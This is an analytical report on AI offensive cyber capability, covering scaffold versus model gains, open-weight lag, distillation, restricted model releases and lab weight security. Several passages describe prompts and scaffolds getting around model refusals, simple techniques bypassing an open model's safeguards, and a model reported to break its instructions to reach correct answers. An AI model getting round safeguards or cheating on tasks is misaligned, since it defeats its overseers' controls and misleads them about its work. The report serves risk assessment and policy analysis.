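A leaked scaffold helps its new owner only as much as it improves the models they can get. Researchers can measure that improvement by testing one model on the same tasks with a plain scaffold and then with a better one. They can also keep the scaffold the same and change the model.

### Why there is no single percentage

Write P(m, s) for the share of tasks that model m completes with scaffold s. Then:

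- scaffold gain for model m = P(m, better scaffold) − P(m, plain scaffold)
- model gain with scaffold s = P(better model, s) − P(weaker model, s)

The number of points a scaffold adds to a model's score depends heavily on the model, so the two don't contribute independently. Some scaffolds do work that a weak model can't do, and a strong model gains little from them because it could do that work itself. Others help the model keep working, for instance by letting it run longer or summarising its earlier steps. A strong model gains more from these, because a weak one tends to waste the extra time.

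The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, reports in *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* that models released since November 2025 can make good use of 10 to 50 times more tokens than testers usually allow. Many older models soon stopped making progress. Models solved about 8% of the tasks only when AISI raised the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens. An average run at the higher limit cost around $10. AISI could not say exactly how much of the improvement came from the scaffold, but all the models used the same type, so the difference between old and new was probably due to the models.

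A claim that "half of the ability lies in the scaffold" therefore means something only for a particular model, scaffold and set of tasks.

### Gains from a better scaffold

The most striking gain comes from a toolkit that carries out the steps of an attack while the model does the planning. *Incalmo* (Singer, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 on 40 simulated networks of 22 to 50 computers, letting it attack each one five times. With a plain command line and a prompt written with an expert's help, the model reached at least one target in 3 of the 40 networks. With the Incalmo toolkit, it did so in 37.

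Capturing one target in five attempts is a generous definition of success, and the model captured every target in only 9 networks. The networks had no active defences, and the attacks relied on publicly known flaws. Anthropic, whose staff took part in the research, acknowledged in 2025 that the team had built some of the tools with the test scenarios in mind. Incalmo would probably do much worse against a real company than it did in these tests.

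The Incalmo toolkit helped mainly by taking over work that the models did badly. It also contains exploits for known flaws, but these don't explain the whole gain. When the team offered ten models a list of small actions instead of a few broad tasks, every one failed on all ten networks in that part of the study. An older model, Sonnet 3.5, also failed on all three networks it was tested on when it had to carry out all the tasks itself instead of passing them to ordinary programs.

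*Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (Riegler, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) describes an even more extreme case, in which a model of 1.2 billion parameters, small enough for a laptop, searched a program of about 550 lines for nine planted flaws. With the full scaffold, the system found all nine. Without the hand-made parts, the model could not trigger any of them, though it did point to two of the faulty lines. But the team had tuned the scaffold against the same nine flaws through five versions, and the system relied almost entirely on conventional security software. The experiment is weak evidence of how much a scaffold adds to a capable model, but it shows that an "AI system" may score highly with almost no contribution from the AI.

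Attackers can also improve a scaffold cheaply without expert help. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) started with an open-weight model that solved 58% of a set of hacking puzzles from a competition for high school students. Using up to eight hours on one high-end chip, costing less than $36, their best method raised that share by more than 40%, to over 81%. The method was to have the model revise its own instructions after each failure.

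Some of that gain comes from retrying, because the 58% counts single attempts and the higher figure counts success in any of several. An attacker can retry freely on a file copied to their own computer, but not on a login page that locks after a few wrong guesses. For targets that limit retries, Wei and colleagues tested other methods, including training the model on 33 of its own successful solutions. Training requires the model's weights, so this method suits someone with an open-weight or stolen model.

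Combining scaffolds helps too. In *Towards Cybersecurity SuperIntelligence (CSI)* (2026), the best single scaffold solved 15 of 33 challenges with a fixed model. Four scaffolds that shared their findings solved 19, but they also had more attempts. Working separately, the four solved 17 different challenges between them.

A scaffold can also affect whether a model agrees to help. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025) tested agents on a real network. Some refused the work, but an agent called ARTEMIS, which used the same underlying models, did not. The researchers concluded that its scaffold and prompts had got around the refusals. In such a case, the scaffold gives access to a skill the model already had.

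Better scaffolds also produce large gains outside hacking, even with very strong models. Liu and colleagues (2026) compared publicly ranked scaffolds that all used the same leading model. On 89 command-line tasks, the success rate ranged from 20% with the worst scaffold to 80% with the best. Someone who already had a decent scaffold would gain much less than 60 percentage points by switching to the best one.

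### Gains from a better model

AISI tracks progress by estimating how long a human expert would need for the longest tasks that a model can complete reliably. It limits every model to 2.5 million tokens per task so that results are comparable. AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed at 80% of tasks that take an expert 16 minutes under this limit. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, the length of tasks that the best models could complete at that success rate had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, which is almost sixfold growth per year. AISI's previous estimate, from November 2025, was a doubling every eight months, or nearly threefold growth per year.

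The jump is largest in writing exploits. Anthropic had its Opus 4.6 model try several hundred times to turn flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits, and it succeeded twice. In the same experiment, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. ExploitBench, an outside test, gives models 41 known flaws in the part of Chrome that runs websites' code. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, a review by a former penetration tester, reports that Mythos Preview achieved the most serious kind of exploit on 16 to 18 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on one or two.

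If a toolkit does the hardest work for every model, the models' scores will be close together, and their differences show up again when they have to do more of the work themselves. This may explain why studies of attacks on whole networks seem to disagree about how much the model matters. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) calls model capability the dominant factor, because Opus 4.6 beat every other model by a wide margin on every platform. Singer and colleagues, however, found that the choice of model was not critical. With the Incalmo toolkit, each of ten models succeeded on 6 to 9 of 10 networks, and small models with the toolkit did far better than large ones without it.

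### Can small models find what Mythos found?

In April 2026, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. Two of the flaws it found became central to a dispute: a 17-year-old one in the operating system FreeBSD and a subtler, 27-year-old one in OpenBSD. Fort argued in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that the advantage in this field lies in "the system, not the model". He had given the relevant pieces of code to eight cheaper models, most of them open-weight. All eight recognised the FreeBSD flaw, including one that costs 11 cents per million tokens, and one of the eight fully explained the OpenBSD flaw.

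Fort's company, AISLE, sells a system of the kind he recommends, and his test was much easier than the one Mythos Preview had faced. Mythos Preview had to search the whole program, while Fort gave the small models the faulty section. His question about OpenBSD also pointed them to the operation that goes wrong. The small models raised many false alarms. After a reader's challenge, Fort tested six of them three times each on the repaired FreeBSD code, and in 12 of the 18 runs the model reported a flaw that was no longer there. Programmers would get too many useless reports from such a system unless something else checked them first. Fort accepts this and says it is why the system around the model matters.

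*Needles and haystacks*, by the security firm Semgrep, describes a harder version of the test. Semgrep gave five models, including Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, the entire files and asked them to find the vulnerability, eight times each. None correctly identified either flaw, and most runs failed even when the testers named the right function. This test was still easier than a real search, because Semgrep told the models that there was something to find.

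Another firm got a different result with two of the same models. Vidoc Security's *We reproduced Anthropic's Mythos findings with public models* reports that Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 reproduced some of the findings when run in OpenCode, a free coding agent, with a procedure that split the code into sections and reviewed each in turn. The two firms also used different prompts and scoring, so the comparison isn't clean, but it suggests that a fairly simple scaffold can make up some of the difference in finding flaws. Both models were leading commercial ones at the time, so the result doesn't support the claim about small models. The Decoder's headline, *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles*, went well beyond what either replication showed.

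Fort also pointed to curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in it. After the curl team fixed that flaw, AISLE's system found six more. This is good evidence that a complete system with other models can beat Mythos Preview at finding flaws in some programs. But AISLE uses a range of models, so the result doesn't show what a small model can do.

The research group Epoch AI gives the most convincing verdict in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It combined about fifteen tests, most of them of exploit writing, and put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the previous trend, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. It judged the practical gain in finding flaws unclear, because companies were also spending far more on searching. A good scaffold with ordinary models can therefore probably replace much of what Mythos Preview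 does in finding flaws, but there is little sign that it can do the same for writing exploits.

### Publishing offensive scaffolds

These results give a fairly strong reason to keep some scaffolds closed. Training a new model takes a lot of money and time, but a published scaffold can improve existing models immediately. People who could not have built the scaffold themselves gain the most. Riegler and colleagues say their scaffold took months of work and specialist knowledge, which most attackers lack. They also say that scaffolds become a commodity once published, and that state-backed groups and organised criminals can build their own anyway. Secrecy therefore protects mainly against less skilled attackers, who are the most numerous.

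Singer and colleagues published Incalmo in full. They argue that defenders have historically gained more than attackers from tools that both can use, and that companies could test their networks far more often if a test cost $15 instead of a specialist team's fees. They also told the leading model companies about their results so that the companies could watch for this kind of use, a precaution that only works for closed models.

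Publication also lets other people check the results. An early version of the scaffold in Riegler and colleagues' study appeared to find every flaw because it was reading the answers from comments in the code. The team caught this mistake, but outsiders can't catch such an error if the scaffold is kept private.

Fang, Bindu and colleagues made the opposite choice in *LLM Agents Can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (2024), withholding their agent's prompts from the public at OpenAI's request. With GPT-4, the agent exploited 87% of 15 known flaws. It had only 91 lines of code, so a competent attacker could have written a similar one quickly, while other researchers could not simply rerun the experiment. Withholding makes more sense for something like Incalmo, which took far more work to build.

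Attackers build their own scaffolds. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* describes a group that made an attack framework out of Claude Code and openly available tools. The group did this months before Claude Code's source leaked, so it did not need the leaked files.

The largest deliberate release came from the AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Teams built systems to find and repair flaws without human help. In the final in August 2025, the systems found 54 planted flaws, 77% of the total, and repaired 43, according to The Record's *AI Cyber Challenge winners at DEF CON 2025*. In the semifinal a year earlier, they found 37%. Models and scaffolds both improved in between, so the rise can't be credited to either alone.

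DARPA confirms that the systems of all seven finalists in its AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) are now open source. The security firm Trail of Bits, whose system Buttercup came second, invited software projects to use it. Andrew Carney, who managed the contest, told CyberScoop that he hoped programmers would use the systems while writing code and that other people would improve them. One of the seven, FuzzingBrain, has since found 62 vulnerabilities in 26 projects, according to daily.dev's *AIxCC challenge impact on open source security*.

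An attacker could use the part of these systems that finds flaws and ignore the part that repairs them. Even so, the case for releasing them is stronger than the case for releasing Incalmo. The maintainer of a free program can use Buttercup to find and repair its flaws, while a company that runs Incalmo gets a list of weaknesses that it still has to fix before someone else runs Incalmo against it.

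### Whether the advantage shrinks

Keeping a scaffold secret matters less each year if better models can do without it, and there is some evidence that they can. In the first Incalmo tests, the most any model did without the toolkit was steal a single file from one of ten networks. In January 2026, Anthropic reported that Sonnet 4.5, using only standard tools, succeeded in two of five attempts on a simulation of the 2017 break-in at the credit agency Equifax. But it still needed the toolkit on five of the nine networks in that test.

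Ordinary programming shows a similar pattern. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) collects scores on a test of fixing software bugs:

| Model | Lowest score with any scaffold | Highest score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 33.6% | 53.6% | 20.0 points |
| Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 | 73.2% | 77.6% | 4.4 points |

Part of the narrowing is automatic, because a model that already solves three-quarters of the problems has less room to improve. A fairer measure is the share of otherwise unsolved problems that the best scaffold solves. This falls from 30% for the older model to 16% for the newer ones, so the advantage shrinks by about half rather than four-fifths. The comparison is rough because it covers six scaffolds for the older model and only three for the newer ones, which are two different models.

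Liu and colleagues found a 60-point range with a leading model, which is evidence against a general decline in how much scaffolds matter. So is AISI's finding that newer models gain more from long runs, since those runs need a scaffold that can keep track of them. Most likely, each scaffold loses its advantage on tasks that models learn to do alone, while new scaffolds help with tasks that are still too hard for models by themselves. A leaked scaffold would then become obsolete much as a leaked exploit does, but because of better models rather than a patch.

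A good test would run several generations of models with the same few scaffolds, including a very plain one, on tasks that even the newest model often fails. Every combination would need the same budget and many attempts. *SWE-Test* (2026) comes close to this design. It tests seven models with several scaffolds for finding vulnerabilities, but gives each combination only one attempt per task, so luck could account for small differences.

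For leaks, the most useful result would be how long it takes a new model with a plain scaffold to match an older model with the leaked scaffold. When the older model used the Incalmo scaffold, newer models matched it within about a year on four of the nine networks, but not on the other five.

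## How much time keeping a model closed buys

Keeping a model closed delays the spread of its abilities only until someone publishes an open-weight model that can do the same things. After that, people can get those abilities without stealing anything. A leak mainly makes the abilities available sooner, so a leak that comes late enough changes very little.

### Counting the months

Let L be the lag of open-weight models: the months between the launch of a closed model and the release of an open-weight model that matches it. Let t be the months from the launch to the leak. Then:

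months brought forward = max(0, L − t)

The result can't fall below zero, because a leak doesn't make the capability available any sooner if an open-weight model has already matched it. If a thief takes the model before launch, t is negative and the result is larger than L.

The lag depends on which abilities are compared. For hacking, Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, gives the figure in the title, which Epoch AI published in October 2026. For general ability, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found a lag of about three months on 3 December. With 6.5 and 3 as the values of L, the formula gives these results:

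| When the weights leak | Hacking (L = 6.5) | General ability (L = 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Three months before launch | 9.5 months | 6 months |
| On launch day | 6.5 months | 3 months |
| Two months after launch | 4.5 months | 1 month |
| Four months after launch | 2.5 months | 0 |

The calculation assumes that the weights become public. If one government steals them and keeps the theft secret, only that government gets the head start. The calculation also assumes a single leak, but an intruder who stayed in a laboratory's network and copied every new model would keep the advantage as long as the access lasted.

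The lag, L, could change. The strongest open-weight models come from a few Chinese companies, and if those companies stopped publishing weights, the lag would grow and a leak would do more damage. A leak could also shorten the lag for later models, because other developers would learn from the leaked one.

Some models never go on sale, so they have no launch date. For those, one can count the time from the leak to the first open-weight release that matches the leaked model. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached a given score with private models well before the public saw that score.

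### What the lag figures measure

Raschka used an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis to find, for each open-weight model, the first closed model on public sale that had scored as high. The best open-weight model on 3 December was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It matched Claude Fable 5.1, which had come out 93 days earlier.

But Kimi's weights had already been public for 29 of those days, so the wait for a match was 64 days. If Fable 5.1 had leaked two months after its launch, its abilities would have become public about three days early. Other open-weight models took longer, with Kimi K3 taking 95 days, DeepSeek-R1 taking 130, and Amazon's Ergo, the best American one, taking 175. Three months is a reasonable value for L, but it could easily be off by a month or two for any particular model.

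Extending a trend line doesn't help much in predicting how far open models will lag behind closed ones. In June 2026, Dborin's *Prediction* showed that the trend on one popular index, if it continued, would bring the lag to zero on 3 December 2026. Across 18 benchmarks, however, he found that the average lag was holding steady at just under five months. On 3 December, Raschka's index showed a lag of 93 days.

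The measured lag between closed and open models depends on the choice of test at least as much as on the date. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of 8 to 10 months where the questions are private, but only 4 to 6 months where they are public. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or not, which may explain the difference. Tests also become less useful once the best models score near the maximum, because a weaker model can then look equal. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* therefore compares each generation of models on its own set of tests.

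Open models may not be further behind in hacking than in general ability. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026), a US government evaluation, compared a new open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai with older American ones. The Z.ai model's hacking ability matched that of an American model four months older, and its general ability matched that of one six months older. The Epoch AI and Raschka figures show the opposite, with a longer lag in hacking.

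AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* tested the same model, GLM-5.2, on 70 short hacking tasks, where it did about as well as a closed model released four months before it. In a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, which would take an expert about 20 hours, it only got as far as a model nearly seven months older. The lag had narrowed from the 6 to 10 months AISI measured through most of 2025.

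A single score can mislead about how quickly open-weight models catch up with closed ones. Within three months of the June launch of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, Z.ai's next open-weight model, GLM-5.3, had caught up with it on one security test but not on another. According to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, against 83.8% for Mythos 5, but only 54.4% on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits, against 78% for Mythos 5.

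Two other things would make GLM-5.3 look better than it is. Z.ai had trained it specifically on this kind of task, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Pogorelec's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) describes tests by the security firm Irregular in which the model broke its instructions.

Measuring the gap in months can also make open models look worse than they are, because it ignores price. AISI paid about $85 for a long run with either of the two closed models it used for comparison. It estimated that such a run would cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a weaker Chinese model. For the same money, an attacker could make about 70 times as many attempts with DeepSeek V4-Pro as with either closed model, and may get more out of it as a result.

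The best recent comparison is AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), which used three new simulated networks with stronger defences. Moonshot published Kimi's weights five months after Anthropic launched Mythos 5. With that lag, a leak two months after launch would make weights with comparable capabilities public three months sooner.

### Distillation as a leak through the front door

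Every closed model on public sale is exposed to distillation, because anyone who can buy access can try it. Stealing the weights gives the thief the model at time t, whereas distillation shortens L by helping rival open-weight models reach the same level sooner.

The most detailed accusation came on 8 September 2026, when the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. They said DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, likely with the Chinese government's awareness.

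According to the agencies, the firms hid their requests by sending them through cloud providers, resellers and a grey market of proxies called "transfer stations". Teams of developers shared premium subscriptions to save money. When a provider blocked one route, the firms' systems automatically switched to another. The agencies call distillation the core of the firms' strategy and say it made development much faster and cheaper, but they don't estimate in their summary how many months it saved.

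Kimi K3's performance suggests that distillation has limits. The agencies say Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train it. Fable 5 went on sale on 9 June, and CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* dates Kimi K3's release to 16 July, so Moonshot had at most 37 days to collect and use that data. When its weights came out, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind on Raschka's measure, which means it matched a closed model older than Fable 5. The data may have improved particular skills, but it did not make Kimi K3 as capable as Fable 5.

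The advisory also gets some dates wrong. It says that DeepSeek distilled several American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but two of them, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out in August and September 2025, well after the first release of R1. These errors don't refute the main accusation. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had already accused several of the same firms. Both companies can see the traffic to their own models, though they also compete with the firms they accuse.

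None of the six firms responded immediately, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Says Alibaba, DeepSeek Have 'Systematically' Siphoned AI Models*. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state newspaper Global Times, quotes a spokesperson for China's Ministry of Commerce who called the allegations groundless and said that American companies distil models too. The US agencies agree that distillation is a legitimate technique, but they allege that the firms broke the model owners' terms of use and disguised what they were doing.

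The agencies advise AI companies to look for suspicious accounts, share what they learn and subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers. Altered answers could hurt honest customers, who would have no way of knowing that a company wrongly suspected them. Companies could prevent distillation more reliably by not selling the model at all.

### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

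On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to Mythos Preview so they could find and fix flaws before attackers had a comparable model. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, 40 organisations in the United States and Britain had access later that month.

Two weeks after the announcement, Anthropic was investigating claims that unauthorised users had got into Mythos Preview. Anthropic could cut off any such users once it found them. But every organisation with access has its own staff, suppliers and passwords, so a model that 40 organisations use is much harder to guard than one used only inside the laboratory.

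Similar models went on general sale nine weeks after the announcement. Security Point Break's *Anthropic puts Mythos on a leash* (2026) explains that Claude Fable 5, which anyone could buy from June, was the same underlying model as the new Mythos 5. Fable 5's safeguards sent risky requests to a weaker system. Anthropic lifted some of these safeguards for Mythos 5 and reserved it for vetted defenders. The public got most of the model's general ability, but not unrestricted use of its hacking skills.

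Those skills became much easier to get in late August, when Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the company first spent two weeks testing the model's safety with selected partners. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), a study by Anthropic, found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests but failed against Claude. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this comparison, but people routinely strip the safeguards from open-weight models anyway.

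Restricting Mythos Preview gave defenders a little under five months before GLM-5.3, a model with broadly similar skills, was free to download. In that time they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues, though that count includes flaws whether or not they were fixed. Since patches can take months to reach every machine, many of the flaws found late in that period were probably still open on some machines when GLM-5.3 came out.

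Fixing a flaw can also help attackers find it. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested GLM-5.3 on Firefox, whose developers publish corrected code before the update reaches users. The model worked out the flaws from the corrections and built working exploits for six recent versions, at about $1,000 each. The exploits let an attacker read files on a victim's computer if the victim just opened a web page.

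The count of flaws therefore understates the value of the months before August. Few attackers had a model this capable then, so software makers could publish a fix with less risk that someone would turn it into an exploit within days. A leak of Mythos Preview's weights in April would have ended that period just as large numbers of fixes were starting to come out.

### Would a leak in April have been a disaster?

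The AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued in the autumn of 2026 that the world "would have been more or less fine" if Mythos had accidentally come out as an open-weight model in April. He thought there would have been more security incidents, but that they would have sped up an existing trend rather than started a new one. His main evidence was that GLM-5.3 had been public for over a month and little had visibly changed. He was replying to people like the podcast host Rob Wiblin, who had said in April that it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals got Mythos.

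A wave of serious vulnerability disclosures followed, which some called Black October. On 30 October, Lambert (2026) wrote in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that he largely stood by his view but was nervous about it, and that "fine" might not have been the right word. He also pointed out that someone with the Firefox exploit would still have to get people to visit the rigged page.

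GLM-5.3 is an imperfect test of what an April leak would have done, because defenders had already been using Mythos Preview for almost five months when GLM-5.3's weights came out. A quiet September may mean that the danger was exaggerated, or that the head start worked. The October disclosures don't settle the question either, because they count reported flaws rather than successful attacks, and defenders use the same models to find flaws. An April leak would probably have caused considerably more damage than GLM-5.3 did in its first month, but the available record doesn't show how much more.

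In June, defenders still had about two months left before GLM-5.3, because the best open-weight model at the time, GLM-5.2, matched a closed model from February on CAISI's hacking tests. Others thought the restriction was already pointless, which was right about the long run but premature. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) reported that month that the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries, an intelligence alliance led by the United States, no longer believed anyone could keep such abilities away from attackers.

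### What closure costs

Keeping a model closed most directly harms the defenders who don't get access. Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai presented GLM-5.3 as a challenge to the restrictions on Mythos, and that the company argued open-source developers and small security teams should have advanced tools too. Z.ai has an interest in saying so, but it also published a list of 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects. An open model helps some defenders whom a programme with 40 members leaves out.

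How much defenders without access lose depends on which software the defenders with access fix. If a Glasswing partner finds a flaw in a browser or in Linux, everyone who installs the fix is safer. But a small hospital's own software doesn't benefit, because nobody in the programme is likely to look at it. Since Anthropic decides who gets access, it also has a large say in whose software gets checked first.

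Keeping a model closed also limits outside research. AISI notes that some safety research needs the weights, including part of its own work on model transparency. It adds that users can run open models privately, adapt them, and rely on them not to change. The last benefit is also the main danger, because the developer can't withdraw a harmful model after releasing it.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) argues more broadly that a few companies should not control access to AI. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, compares the situation to the early web, when one company tried to control how people got online. Its examples include speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market, and a phone app that diagnoses cassava disease offline for East African farmers.

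These are good reasons for having open models, but neither project needs a model that can write exploits for Chrome. The case for open weights is therefore strongest for models well behind the frontier and weakest for the few that would give attackers a new ability. A delay of several months seems justified for those few if defenders use the time well, since excluded users still get a comparable model afterwards. A permanent restriction would be much harder to justify, and it wouldn't work as long as other companies keep publishing weights.

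### The restricted findings in cryptography

A delay of a few months helps much less when the repair takes years. Banks, phones and government systems rely on a small number of encryption methods, and replacing one means changing equipment and software almost everywhere. By early December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had found weaknesses in cryptography with the help of their models, told the US government and kept the details private.

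The New York Times then reported that the NSA had asked both companies to pause this research and leave any further work to a small team in contact with the agency, according to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026). The companies did not announce a pause in their joint statement on 5 December. They said they did not consider the findings an immediate threat to the public, had restricted access to them, and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks.

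The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research because, she argues, discoveries won't stay in one country or a few laboratories (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, 2026). The lag figures support her argument. If another developer's model can make the same discovery within a year, secrecy will end long before most organisations have changed their encryption. The delay could be longer than the lag between public models, since the companies may have used stronger internal models, but it would have to be many times longer for all organisations to finish the change.

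Keeping the details of a weakness secret can still help if organisations start replacing the weak methods immediately. But officials have to reveal that a problem exists to get them to start, and rivals then know there is something to look for. US officials accepted this risk when they urged a faster switch to new encryption without publishing the weaknesses. The NSA also has a conflict of interest in deciding how long to keep weaknesses secret, because it breaks codes as well as protecting them. It had kept the flaw behind EternalBlue to itself for at least three years.

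## What AI laboratories should protect first

A laboratory can't guard everything equally well, so it has to decide what to protect first. The leaks of the past decade suggest judging each asset by four criteria: whether anyone can recall or patch it after a leak, how much a thief must add to make it useful, how long others would need to build the same thing, and how many people could use it.

### A ranking

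| Place | What the laboratory holds | Recall or patch? | What a thief must add | Time for others to rebuild it | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights of models not yet on sale | No | Computing power | About 3 to 7 months from launch, plus the time until launch | Governments, companies, large gangs |
| 2 | Stored exploits and unreported flaws | Yes, but slowly | A payload, servers, targets | Days to years | Many attackers |
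| 3 | Weights of closed models on sale | No | Computing power | About 3 to 7 months from launch | Governments, companies, large gangs |
| 4 | Training methods | No | Data, computing power, engineers | Unknown, perhaps months | A few large developers |
| 5 | Scaffolds | Hardly | A model | One night to several months | Many, but most have free alternatives |
| 6 | Weights already published | No | Computing power | None | Anyone with the hardware |

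AI laboratories should protect unreleased model weights first because nobody can patch a stolen copy and the thief gets the longest head start. Few people could run the stolen model, but those few would include the attackers with the most money and the clearest plans.

A store of exploits and unreported flaws is a newer problem for laboratories. Their models now find thousands of flaws, and someone has to keep the list until the software makers have fixed them. The list resembles the arsenal that the NSA lost, and attackers would probably start using a leaked copy within days. It ranks below unreleased weights because patches gradually end the danger, while someone with the model can keep finding new flaws. But it is the easiest item to protect, because a laboratory can delete an exploit once it has reported the flaw and the maker has fixed it. Laboratories could therefore reasonably start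 with the list, although it is only the second-largest danger.

Laboratories should guard findings about weaknesses in encryption at least as closely as their unreleased weights, because replacing weak encryption methods takes years. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) reports an NSA warning that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to read later. New encryption can't protect messages they have already recorded.

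The weights of a commercially available model are as easy to misuse as those of an unreleased one, but they lose value every month. At launch, they belong near the top of the list of things to protect. Once an equally capable open-weight model is available, securing them mainly protects the company's business.

Training methods are the hardest item to rank. They help a thief with every later model, so a laboratory that worries more about a rival state's AI programme than about criminals might put them second. But only a few developers have the computers and staff to use them, and they are hard to protect. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that the methods are spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories, and recommend dividing the knowledge so that few people have all of it. In 2023 a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and learned about its technology,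 according to *Closing the AI Security Gap*.

Scaffolds come fifth because good ones are free and one programmer rewrote the core of Claude Code in a night. A specialised attack scaffold that took months to build deserves more protection than an ordinary coding agent. Published weights come last because RAND points out that securing particular copies of a public model has no value.

### RAND's five security levels

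Most discussion of how well laboratories protect their weights uses a scale from *Securing AI Model Weights*. To build the scale, RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts and collected 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to a military takeover. They rated how feasible each was for five classes of attacker, and the scale has one level for each class. A measure against a given attack belongs to the lowest level whose attackers could plausibly carry out that attack. Each level also includes all the measures from the levels below it.

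| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs, and hackers who try everyone at random | Multifactor login, access logs, standard security products |
| 2 | Professionals making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, monitoring of copies, outside security reviews |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | A central store, software that lets staff use weights without copying them, approval by several people |
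| 4 | Most operations by leading state hacking groups | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, confidential computing |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A fully isolated network, supervised access for everyone, protection equal to that for top-secret material |

The higher levels also require independent layers of defence, so that one failure doesn't expose the weights. RAND asks for two layers at level 3, four at level 4 and eight at level 5.

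The experts largely agreed about levels 1 and 2 but not about the top of the scale. Some thought that the level 3 measures would stop any attacker, and others thought that no system could seriously hinder the best state hackers. Some also said that the number of people with access to the weights had to fall to the low tens, while others called such a cut unnecessary or impractical. The levels are a useful common vocabulary, but nobody has shown by experiment that a level 4 system stops a level 4 attacker.

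RAND's 2024 classes of attacker may also be going out of date. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) describes AI as improving every layer of hacking operations, so much that an attack's sophistication no longer reliably shows who is behind it. A criminal gang with a good model may now be able to carry out attacks that RAND expected only from states, so a laboratory that has not improved its security since 2024 is probably easier to steal from than it was then.

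### Where laboratories stand

Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections in May 2025, when it launched Claude Opus 4, and describes them as measures against theft of the model's weights and catastrophic misuse. According to a security blogger's summary of the company's risk report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the protections cover criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or states that attack with new zero-days. Anthropic says that no frontier developer can yet stop those attackers.

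Outside assessments are similar or slightly worse. On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security reviews had put both OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below RAND's level 3. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied both companies, said that neither was fully at that level. According to Faisal, Anthropic replied that RAND had made the assessments without access to Anthropic's internal systems, and Reuters could not verify the report. The reply is a fair criticism of the exact rating, but it hardly affects the main finding, because Anthropic concedes in its own August report that it can't stop the most capable states.

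Practice at some laboratories may be even weaker. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker said that model weights were sometimes still stored on researchers' own machines, including laptops, though laboratories were likely to end this. RAND rules out such storage from level 2 upwards. The speaker named no laboratory, so the remark is only weak evidence.

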